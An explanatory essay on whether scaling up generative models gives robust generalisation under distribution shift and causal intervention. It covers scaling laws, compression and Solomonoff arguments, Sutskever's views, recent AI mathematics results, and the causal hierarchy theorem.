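# Is scaling up generative models enough for strong generalisation under distribution shift and intervention?

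## What scaling, distribution shift and intervention mean

A generative model learns to assign probabilities to data, or to produce new data resembling what it learned from. The language models behind chatbots are generative models of text, and video generators are generative models of image sequences. Developers have found that larger models trained with more data and computing power predict better, and that they can forecast the improvement before training these models. Researchers disagree about whether better prediction is enough for strong generalisation. A model may predict well on data like its training data but fail when conditions change, when somebody acts on the system it predicts, or when something happens that is rare in the training data.

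The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* repeats an example from Jeffrey (1969) in which atmospheric pressure drops, a barometer's reading falls, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. Watching the reading helps to forecast storms, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one, because the pressure drives both the reading and the weather, and the reading has no effect on the weather. A model trained only on years of readings and weather reports could forecast as accurately as those records allow and still have no basis for distinguishing a reading that fell with the pressure from one that someone forced down.

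### Training and scaling laws

The usual training method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability that the model gives to the training data. For text, software first splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens), so it is higher when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8.

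Some video models predict the next frame from earlier frames in much the same way. World models are models of an environment's states and how they change. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, today's dominant world models all generate predictions of what will happen next from current observations.

The expected loss consists of the randomness of the data, which no model can remove, and the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can reduce the mismatch, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the distribution of the data. This distribution is different from the data-generating mechanism, which is the process in the world that produced the data.

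A scaling law describes how the loss falls as model size, data or compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is the quantity being scaled, L∞ is a floor, and α sets how fast the loss approaches it. The exponents tend to be small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on about 20 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Their fit for model size was L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. For compute the exponent was 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These fits have no floor, but Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to flatten eventually.

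The Chinchilla law, which most developers now use, restores the loss floor E and has separate terms for model size N and data D: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The scaling laws above describe loss on data like the training data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) extends Chinchilla and, like most of the scaling-law literature, predicts loss on held-out samples from the training distribution. It explicitly leaves behaviour on other distributions out of scope. Each fit also holds for only one family of architectures, one training distribution and one training recipe. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to estimate how much better a model ten times the size would predict text of the same kind, but has to measure performance on other kinds of text.

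Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a broad web crawl, and found that the losses improved in step with the loss on the training distribution, at a roughly constant offset. This is encouraging for scaling, but the test is mild, because all of these collections consist of ordinary human writing and nobody had intervened in the process that produced them. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) takes a more careful approach with heart recordings. It fits one curve to the test loss on familiar data and another to the loss on unfamiliar data, and only then tests whether the first loss predicts the second.

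### Two senses of scaling

"Scale alone" here means larger models and larger datasets with an unchanged prediction objective and fixed data. "Fixed" means that the data was recorded beforehand, so the model can't affect it. The dataset has to grow along with the model. Bryant and Liu include a term for overfitting, which rises with model size and falls with the number of distinct examples. When they trained small networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best network had around 250,000 parameters, and larger ones did worse.

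Developers of leading AI systems have for some time combined scale with other methods. They first train a model to predict a huge corpus (pre-training), then train it further (post-training). This further training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. Developers also connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and let it write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, rather than from model size alone.

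These additions have their own scaling curves, with different shapes. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning runs and found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the training recipe, and computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. They too fitted their curves to results on problems like those used in training, in this case 1,000 mathematics problems held out at random from the training set.

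Scaling up can also mean using more computation at run time, which changes the best model size. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the Chinchilla scaling law with a model of how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. When the compute budget includes those repeated attempts, the best choice is a smaller model trained for longer than the Chinchilla scaling law alone would give.

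Some methods are harder to classify. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the same kind of text used in ordinary pre-training, so the objective changes but the data do not. Under the strict definition, that is not scale alone. This distinction affects how results should be interpreted. If an agent with tools and reinforcement learning copes with an unfamiliar environment, that does not show that prediction alone would have been enough. Likewise, the failure of a next-token predictor without these additions is weak evidence against a system that has learned from the results of its own actions.

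### How new data can differ from the training data

Let X be a model's input and Y the outcome it should predict. For a language model, X is the text so far and Y is the next token. For a diagnostic model, X might be a patient's symptoms and Y the disease. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y). This distribution factors as P(X)·P(Y|X) and also as P(Y)·P(X|Y), and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which factor changes.

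| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | A clinic starts to see older patients |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | An epidemic makes a disease more common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | Often P(X) | Doctors redefine the disease, so the same results now count as a case |

Covariate shift does not harm a model that has P(Y|X) right everywhere, because the correct answer for each input stays the same. Real models fall short of that, and *Shift Happens* notes that a suboptimal classifier can do worse when the input distribution changes. The likely reason is that a model tends to be least accurate where it had few training examples, and the shift may give it more inputs from those regions.

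Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) indicates in its classification. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If one person in ten has the disease, a positive result means a 50% chance of having it. If one in a hundred has it, the same result means about an 8% chance. The test's error rates have not changed, so anyone who knows the new base rate can correct the probability with Bayes' rule. The term "concept shift" is best reserved for changes in P(Y|X) that a change in base rates does not explain.

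Changes in the relation between inputs and labels are the hard ones. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* gives an extreme example, a yes-or-no task in which the probabilities of the two answers swap. The inputs look the same as before, but the better a model learned the old task, the worse it does on the new one. Robustness to every shift is therefore not a sensible requirement. It is more useful to ask which changes a model should handle and what information it would need to do so.

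Comparing P(Y|X=x) before and after a shift requires x to occur in both periods, but the new inputs may not overlap with the old. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) pairs old inputs with new ones using optimal transport, a method that matches two distributions by moving one onto the other with the least total movement. It then measures how much the outcome distributions differ within each pair.

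A different way to describe an unfamiliar input is by its place relative to the training data:

- **New combinations.** The model has seen red cubes and blue spheres and now meets a blue cube. Every element is familiar, and handling such cases is combinatorial generalisation.
- **Extrapolation.** The model has seen objects moving at up to ten metres per second and now meets one moving at thirty. The value lies outside the range of the training data.
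- **Rare events.** The event belongs to the training distribution but happens so seldom that the dataset may hold few examples or none. An event with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million independent samples.

Rare events can occur without any distribution shift. They contribute little to average loss, so they are easy to miss in a scaling curve. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that safety-critical failures and rare faults in physical systems may never appear in a static training corpus.

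### Mechanisms and interventions

None of the definitions so far mentions causes. To separate watching the barometer from moving its needle, one needs a description of how the data come about. A structural causal model supplies it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a set of background variables with a probability distribution, a set of variables inside the model, and one function for each inside variable that computes its value from its direct causes and the background. For the barometer three equations will do:

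pressure ← background weather
reading ← f(pressure, instrument noise)
storm ← g(pressure, other conditions)

Pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes the reading and the storm correlated although neither affects the other. If pressure is not recorded, it is also a latent variable, one that affects the data without appearing in them.

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Under do(reading = low), the second line becomes "reading ← low" and the third line stays the same, so P(storm | do(reading = low)) is just the ordinary frequency of storms, even though P(storm | reading = low) is high.

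The two quantities can even lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case with a drug for a disease that a quarter of the population naturally resists. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, so it helps most of the people who receive it.

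| Share of patients surviving | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| As doctors prescribe it, P(Y=1\|X=x) | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| If everyone had the same treatment, P(Y=1\|do(X=x)) | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Giving the drug to everybody would lower survival from 40% to 25%, even though the drug looks like a large benefit in the records. Training a generative model on a billion such records instead of a million would make its estimate of the 0.74 more precise but bring it no closer to 0.25, because 0.74 is the correct estimate under the training objective. The same chapter proves more generally that observational data almost always leave some effects of interventions undetermined unless one adds assumptions (the causal hierarchy theorem).

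Interventions give a second way to describe distribution shift. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats shifts as changes to particular mechanisms while the rest stay the same. An intervention can fix a variable at a constant, move its value by a set amount, add noise to it, or replace its whole conditional distribution. Examples include shifting an object within an image and changing the starting conditions of a simulated environment.

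Two shifts that look alike in the input can have very different consequences. Suppose a storm forecaster suddenly sees many more low barometer readings. If a wet season has brought low pressure and the barometer is accurate, the old rule still works, and the change in P(X) is close to a pure covariate shift. If a child has been playing with the needle, the atmosphere produces storms exactly as before, but P(storm | reading) has changed and the rule is useless, so the change in P(X) comes with a concept shift. Which shift the forecaster faces depends on the causal structure, which Richens and Everitt point out cannot in general be determined from the joint distribution P(X,Y). They also prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps its regret (its shortfall against the best possible policy) low across a large enough set of such shifts.

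Richens and Everitt name two kinds of shift that fit the scheme less well: changes in which variables exist, and selection bias. For example, a hospital's records cover only people ill enough to be admitted. If the hospital changes its admission rule, the data change even though nothing about disease or symptoms has. Representing this requires adding a variable for being in the sample and conditioning on it, which is filtering rather than intervening. This exception is large, since *Shift Happens* notes that many cases of covariate shift can be modelled as sample selection bias. Internet text is also a selected sample, because it contains only what people chose to write down and publish.

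### Four positions and five questions

Researchers have drawn four conclusions about what strong generalisation takes.

- **Scaled prediction suffices.** To predict varied data well enough, a model has to capture the processes behind them, so reliability under change comes with size and breadth of data.
- **Observations underdetermine the mechanism.** Different processes can produce the same data, so even a perfect predictor may have the wrong one, and more data of the same kind cannot correct it.
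- **Models need explicit latent structure.** Designers should build in variables for hidden causes, and mechanisms that can change one at a time.
- **Scale suffices once training includes actions and experiments.** Models lack data about what happens when somebody intervenes, and with enough of it general-purpose learning will do the rest.

These are not four exclusive camps. Someone can accept underdetermination as a piece of mathematics and then favour either built-in structure or experiments as the remedy, or think that real data are varied enough for the problem seldom to matter. The disagreements that evidence can bear on are narrower:

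1. Do accurate predictors learn the law behind the data, or some other rule that fits the same data?
2. Do larger models hold up better when the distribution changes?
3. Can generative models predict the effects of interventions?
4. Does more data eventually cover rare events?
5. Does built-in causal structure beat scale when researchers compare the two directly?

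## The case that scaling up prediction is enough

The argument for relying on scaled prediction starts from compression. Any model that assigns probabilities to the next token can be used to compress text, because a standard technique called arithmetic coding stores a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. The model's average loss therefore determines the size of the compressed file. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a 50,257-token vocabulary needs about 15.6 bits per token, or nearly 2 terabytes for a trillion tokens. With a loss of 2 nats per token, the same text takes about 2.9 bits per token, or 0.36 terabytes.

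To make a file much smaller, a compressor has to exploit regularities in the data. A table of the planets' positions over a thousand years fills many pages, but a short program containing the law of gravitation, the masses and the starting positions can print all of it. The program is short because it computes the positions in much the way the solar system produces them. Advocates of scaling argue that the same applies to text. People with beliefs and aims wrote the text, mostly about a world with stable laws, so the most efficient way to predict a huge and varied collection of it should be to represent those people and laws.

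Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was then its chief scientist, made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He argued that predicting the next token well requires understanding the "underlying reality" that produced it. He used the idea to answer the objection that a model trained to imitate people can never surpass them. One could ask the model what a person of great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, a model that has learned how people's characteristics shape their behaviour could extrapolate to one, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Others have long linked compression with intelligence, including the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who has offered a cash prize since 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia.

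Sutskever gave a more mathematical version in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarises and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. Let X be a large unlabelled dataset, such as web text, and Y the data for a task someone cares about. A good compressor makes the two files smaller together than separately, and the saving measures the structure they share. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, K(X), and for any other compressor C

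K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + K(C) + constant,

because one way to output X is to run C's own decompression software on the file that C made. No rival can therefore beat the ideal compressor by more than roughly the length of the rival's software.

No computer can run the ideal compressor, since it would have to search through all programs. Sutskever relates it to real systems by describing a neural network as a small computer and training as a search through the programs it can run. This is an analogy, and no theorem guarantees that training finds the shortest program or anything close to it. He also says in the talk that an ideal compressor extracts all the help that X can give with Y, but that X may be useless for Y. He adds that the classical guarantees for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) require the training and test distributions to be the same.

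### Solomonoff's bound

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor of this kind in 1964. It gives every program that could be producing a sequence of bits a starting weight of 2^(−length), then shifts the weight towards programs that fit the bits seen so far. In a blog post on Sutskever's talk, Kim finds the talk's reasoning needlessly complicated, because the scheme it describes amounts to looking for the shortest program that generates all the data, as Solomonoff's does.

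Solomonoff later proved how fast this predictor learns. Let μ be the true source, which can be any probability distribution over bit sequences that a program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Write M for the universal predictor and x₍<t₎ for the bits before step t. Then

Σₜ E_μ[(M(1|x₍<t₎) − μ(1|x₍<t₎))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ),

where the sum runs over all steps, however many there are. The proof is short:

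1. M is a weighted mixture that includes μ with a weight of at least 2^(−K(μ)), so M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ))·μ(x) for every sequence x.
2. Taking logarithms, compressing a sequence with M costs at most K(μ) bits more than compressing it with the true source, however long the sequence is.
3. When each prediction concerns a single bit, the squared error is at most half the expected extra cost, measured in natural-log units. One bit is ln 2 of these units, which gives the factor (ln 2)/2.

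If the shortest program for the source is 1,000 bits long, the total expected squared error is at most 347. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.00035 per prediction, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.02 between the predicted and true probabilities. This bound holds even though the predictor starts with no knowledge of the source, and it fits the advocates' intuition that a world with short laws is easy to learn. Real networks can at least be trained towards this behaviour. The University of Cambridge's *A Tutorial on Algorithmic Information Theory in Modern ML* describes work by Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), who trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor using the output of universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program.

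The theorem is limited because its expectation, E_μ, averages only over sequences that μ itself produces. Suppose μ generates the readings and storms at a weather station where nobody touches the barometer. If someone then pushes the needle down, the next bits come from a different source, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that M will predict them well. Histories that μ would almost never produce contribute almost nothing to the average, so M's predictions after such a history can be badly wrong without violating the bound.

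The theorem still applies when an intervention changes the source, because "μ until Tuesday, then the altered source" is itself a computable source. The error bound grows only by the number of bits needed to describe the change, which may be few if the intervention replaces a single line of the program. But the predictor makes those extra errors after the change, while it observes the results, so the theorem guarantees that it will recover from an intervention, not that its first forecast afterwards will be accurate. The guarantee also assumes that the predictor keeps learning, whereas a network with fixed parameters can adapt only to what appears in its current input.

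### Three arguments from the nature of real data

Real training data are much richer than one station's weather log, and advocates have three arguments for why this might get around the limit.

A model trained on text only observes documents, but some of those documents report the results of interventions. Suppose a drug looks beneficial in hospital records but would lower survival from 40% to 25% if everyone received it. A model trained only on the records cannot learn this. If the training text also includes a report of a randomised trial, predicting the numbers in that report means predicting the effect of an intervention. Text also contains general principles, such as that correlation is not causation, and many particular facts, such as that the moon causes the tides. In an online debate in 2022, one AI safety researcher argued that people, too, mostly learn science from books and papers,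 without running the trials themselves.

The comparison with people is imperfect because, as another participant objected, human readers already have an intuitive grasp of cause and effect. Written experiments also cover only what somebody tried and reported, though they may teach a model something about how to run new ones. They can't include the effects of the model's own future actions in settings where nobody has yet used it. A model may also fail to apply what it has read. It may correctly answer that barometers don't cause storms and still treat a reading that someone has forced as a storm warning when it makes a forecast. Whether models absorb explicit statements into the rest of their reasoning was an open question in the same debate, and only testing can settle it.

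The second argument is that large networks can infer hidden variables from their effects. This was a reply to critics of scaling, who had argued that a model which cannot observe a common cause has no single correct P(Y|X) to learn, because the relation varies with how frequent that cause is in each place. For example, twenty instruments that all respond to air pressure have 190 pairwise correlations between their readings. A model can account for all 190 with one hidden quantity and twenty numbers for how strongly each instrument responds. Training that rewards compression therefore favours representing something like air pressure, even if air pressure never appears in the data.

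Such a model could even detect an intervention. Suppose someone tampered with the barometer in 1% of the periods in the training data, and no storm follows a low reading 20% of the time when the barometer is working and 90% of the time when someone has tampered with it. By Bayes' rule, three low readings in a row without a storm raise the probability of tampering from 1% to about 48%, and five raise it to about 95%. The model could then stop relying on the barometer without any change to the model's parameters.

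The example works only if the training data includes tampering. If nobody had ever touched the needle, the model would have no particular reason to learn what tampering looks like. The researchers in the 2022 debate also disagreed about whether passive data can confirm a guess about a hidden cause. One of them cited Gregor Mendel, who inferred hereditary factors he could not observe. The reply was that Mendel had to intervene to find them, and his evidence did come from plants he had crossed deliberately.

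The third argument applies compression to spurious patterns, meaning correlations that hold only while some unmentioned condition does. Such a pattern may take few bits to encode, but each failure adds more. For example, the rule "low reading, so expect a storm" might take 1,000 fewer bits to write down than an account that includes pressure, but fail once in a thousand records and need 5 extra bits each time. The failures would cancel the saving after 200,000 records and add up to 5 million bits after a billion. As data and models grow, fewer descriptions compress well enough to compete, and the true causal structure should remain among them.

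I find no flaw in this arithmetic.

 

However, it applies only to patterns that fail somewhere in the training data. If the barometer's needle always moved freely, the shortcut adds no error at any scale, and training favours the shorter description even if it is wrong about causes. A good predictor should also keep using the barometer wherever pressure is unrecorded, since the reading is the best evidence available. So some spurious patterns will not fade. Another participant put forward the more defensible version of the claim, that models learn the causal relations alongside the spurious ones and use whichever lowers the loss. All three arguments therefore need varied training data, with enough cases in which the usual correlations break.

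### Sutskever's later view

Sutskever no longer presents scale as sufficient. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Patel interviewed him again that November, after he had left OpenAI and while he was running Safe Superintelligence. He said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem. He thought making them a hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform everything, and he noted that pre-training data are finite. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, now giving way to an age of research "just with big computers".

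His example was a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by restoring the first. He suspects that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, and he compared the resulting models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A student who did well after 100 hours would probably have a better career. He pointed out that people learn reliably even in mathematics and programming, which evolution can hardly have prepared them for, and took this as a sign that humans have a better way of learning.

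Three days after the interview, Sutskever qualified it on X. He expects scaling to keep producing improvements without stalling but thinks something important will still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). His position has changed less since 2023 than it may seem. In the 2023 interview, he already doubted that the existing paradigm would be the final form of general AI and named reliability as the most likely reason for disappointment. In 2025 he still accepted the premise of the compression argument, describing pre-training data as the whole world as people project it onto text. He hasn't given up on large computers either. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that his company gained access to the platform in July 2026.

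### The mathematical results of 2026

Since Sutskever made those remarks, AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics. This is now the best evidence that large models can go beyond their training data. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI had found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that an internal version of the model Astra produced these results, and that OpenAI put the cost below $2,000 each. Willison also notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

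OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and in October published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made headway on about one in eleven, a very high rate for open research problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

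The most famous result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker version, which human experts had been able to understand. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the full hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed that the steps were valid.

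No model could have retrieved these proofs from its training data, because nobody had written them. That rules out the simplest sceptical view, that a language model only repeats or lightly rearranges what it has read. The proofs are much weaker evidence about how well models handle a world that changes. The rules of logic are the same in an unsolved problem as in a textbook exercise, and a valid proof is valid whoever writes it. In distribution-shift terms, the inputs are new, but the relation between an argument and its correctness stays the same, and there is no hidden confounder. A model could be very good at proofs and still misjudge what happens when a hospital changes its prescribing rules. Interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules by acting, come closer to testing this.

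The proofs also don't isolate the effect of prediction. More is public about the training of an earlier OpenAI model, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 of 42 points. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, called it "a next-word prediction machine" that had produced genuinely creative proofs without any tools. The model does produce its output one token at a time, but its training involved more than prediction. Alexander Wei, one of its developers, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and extra computation at run time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. His colleague Hsu told Scientific American that the team had raised the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprising gains.

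Advocates can answer that this is still scaling. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that more compute improves performance in large-scale reinforcement learning, as it did in pre-training. But reinforcement learning uses a different objective and data from the model's own attempts, so it goes beyond scaling up prediction. Much less is public about how developers trained the models behind the 2026 proofs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions targeted training for professional environments, which is also an addition to prediction, and in the Riemann case a professional mathematician worked with the model. To find out how much prediction contributed, developers would have to give a model with only pre-training the same problems and thinking time as the finished system, and compare their success rates.

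## The case that observations do not reveal how the data were produced

Critics of relying on prediction can accept nearly all of the compression argument. Suppose a large enough model matches the distribution of its training data exactly. Several mechanisms can produce that distribution, and they may give different results when somebody intervenes. Two yes-or-no variables are enough to show this.

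Some hypothetical shops record each week whether they advertised (X = 1) and whether sales were high (Y = 1). In model A, a fair coin determines X, and Y copies X with probability 0.9, so advertising increases sales. In model B, the coin determines Y, and X copies Y with probability 0.9, perhaps because shops advertise when they have money. In model C, a hidden coin Z determines X, and Y copies Z with probability 0.9, so neither X nor Y affects the other. Z might represent whether the week falls in a holiday season.

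| | Model A (X → Y) | Model B (Y → X) | Model C (X ← Z → Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X=1, Y=1) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| P(Y=1\|X=1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y=1\|do(X=1)) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(X=1\|do(Y=1)) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

X and Y have the same joint distribution in all three models. Making every shop advertise means replacing the equation for X with X = 1. In A, sales still copy advertising, so they are high 90% of the time. In B the coin determines sales whatever the shop does, and in C sales depend only on the season, so in both models they are high 50% of the time.

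A perfect predictor of these records has a loss of about 1.47 bits per week under any of the three models, so the loss can't be used to tell which one is true. A million weeks of data would fix the conditional probability of 0.9 to within about 0.001 but would not help in choosing between 0.9 and 0.5. A preference for short descriptions doesn't help either. A and B are the same program with the variable names exchanged, and C is slightly longer, so the preference would count against C even if the season did drive everything.

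If we knew that shops decide on advertising before the week's sales come in, we could rule out B but not C. Two experiments could distinguish all three. Choosing the advertising weeks at random separates A from B and C, and raising sales artificially, for example by sending in paid buyers, separates B from C.

The records still limit the possible answers. The shop advertised in half of all weeks, and forcing it to advertise in those weeks would change nothing. Weeks with both advertising and high sales therefore contribute 0.45 to P(Y=1|do(X=1)) under any mechanism. In the weeks without advertising, forced advertising could produce high sales in anywhere from none to all of them. The probability must lie between 0.45 and 0.95. More records of the same kind cannot narrow that interval, because its width is the share of weeks without advertising.

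### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues generalised examples like this into a theorem. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions about a system into three layers called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers probabilities such as P(Y|X), doing covers those such as P(Y|do(X)), and imagining covers what would have happened in particular cases if things had gone differently. In their example of the drug that saves resistant patients and kills the others, about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug, and about 89% of the untreated survivors would have died from it. No experiment can measure either figure directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

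A higher layer collapses to a lower one if every structural causal model that agrees with the true one about the lower layer also agrees with it about the higher layer. If the interventional layer collapsed to the observational layer, anyone with complete observational data could work out the effects of interventions from any causal model that fits the data. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the layers almost never collapse.

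Each causal model can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the model's probabilities at the third layer. "Almost never" means that, in the space of these points, those where any collapse occurs have measure zero. They fill no volume, just as a line fills no area in a plane. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space has zero probability of being an exception.

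For every causal model, another model has the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions. When the recorded variables depend on one another, one such model has a single hidden variable that sets all of them, and no effects between them. Model C is related to model A in roughly this way. Bareinboim and colleagues need the word "almost" only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals, where exceptions exist, such as a fair coin X that Y copies without error. Real mechanisms aren't a random sample, so they might all be exceptions at that step, but none can be an exception at the step from observations to interventions.

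Even when no recorded variable depends on another, a rival model that fits the data equally well can include an effect that the data do not show. Suppose two unrecorded fair coin flips, U₁ and U₂, describe each patient. Doctors treat the patient if the flips match, and patients with U₁ = 1 recover with or without treatment. Treatment would also cure patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, but they never receive it because their flips don't match. In the records, half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated ones. Yet treating everybody would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. So a lack of correlation does not prove that a treatment does nothing, even with unlimited data.

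Their remark that the hierarchy is independent of computing power is especially relevant to the dispute about scaling. If someone can express only questions from one layer, no amount of computation or data will yield answers at a higher one. The theorem concerns what data determine without assumptions about the mechanism, and they warn against reading it as a general ban on causal inference. Fairly mild assumptions can make a good deal of causal inference possible. For example, two variables may be independent overall but correlated among cases that share the same value of a third. If such patterns don't arise by coincidence (an assumption known as faithfulness), the third variable cannot be a cause of either. Faithfulness does not help when there are only two correlated variables, such as advertising and sales.

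### Why more expressive networks do not escape

A large enough neural network can approximate any function, so it should be able to represent the true mechanism, but training on observations may not find it. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines neural causal models, in which a separate network computes each recorded variable from its direct causes and random noise, and variables with a hidden common cause share a source of noise. The paper proves that for every structural causal model there is a neural one that matches it at all three layers. It also proves that the hierarchy theorem still applies, so matching the observational distribution perfectly almost never guarantees matching the effects of interventions.

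The two results are compatible because a flexible class of models contains both the true model and others that fit the observations equally well. For the shop records, one setting of the parameters behaves like A and another behaves like C, and both reach the lowest possible loss. Which one training reaches depends on the starting point and on the network's inductive bias (the kinds of function it tends to settle on when the data allow several). Adding parameters does not remove the alternatives and may well add more.

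A language model has one disadvantage compared with a neural causal model. A neural causal model has an equation for X that a user can overwrite, whereas a next-token predictor has only the probability of the next token given the text so far, so a user can pose an intervention only by describing it in the text. Ordinary training on records from C also penalises the interventional answer. After a week with advertising, a predictor that gave high sales the interventional probability of 0.5 would have an average loss of 1 bit on the sales figure, against 0.47 bits for one that gave 0.9, which is the correct prediction as long as nobody intervenes on the advertising.

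Xia and colleagues quote Pearl's claim that deep learning systems "will never be able to answer questions about interventions" if they use only observational data and have no causal model. Xia and colleagues address the second condition by restricting the networks in advance to those that fit a causal graph. The graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and it marks pairs that share a hidden cause. Their algorithm then decides whether the graph and the data together determine an effect, and estimates the effect if they do.

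### When even the causal effect is not enough

Someone who knows the causal effect of X on Y can still predict badly after an intervention. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, judge each predictor by its worst squared error across a set of interventions. They say a training distribution allows generalisation if, for any tolerance, however small, some predictor's worst-case error is within that tolerance of the best achievable under every mechanism that could have produced the distribution. The condition must cover every such mechanism because the data alone are not enough to identify the real one.

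Their counterexample has a hidden variable H that affects both X and Y:

H = σ·ε_H
X = γA + ε_X + H/σ
Y = βX + ε_Y + H/σ

The ε terms are independent noise, σ is a positive number that sets the scale of H, and A is a recorded influence on X that allows an analyst to work out the causal slope β. Since H/σ is just ε_H, the scale σ cancels, and the training data look the same whatever its value. Now let an intervention set X = H. Substituting gives

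Y = (β + 1/σ)·X + ε_Y,

so the best slope for prediction depends on a number that has left no trace in the data. If β = 1, the best slope is 2 when σ = 1 and 11 when σ = 0.1. Using the causal slope β at least keeps the error bounded. With any other slope it can be arbitrarily large. If ε_H has variance 1 and σ = 100, a slope that is 0.5 too high has a squared error about 2,400 above the best possible.

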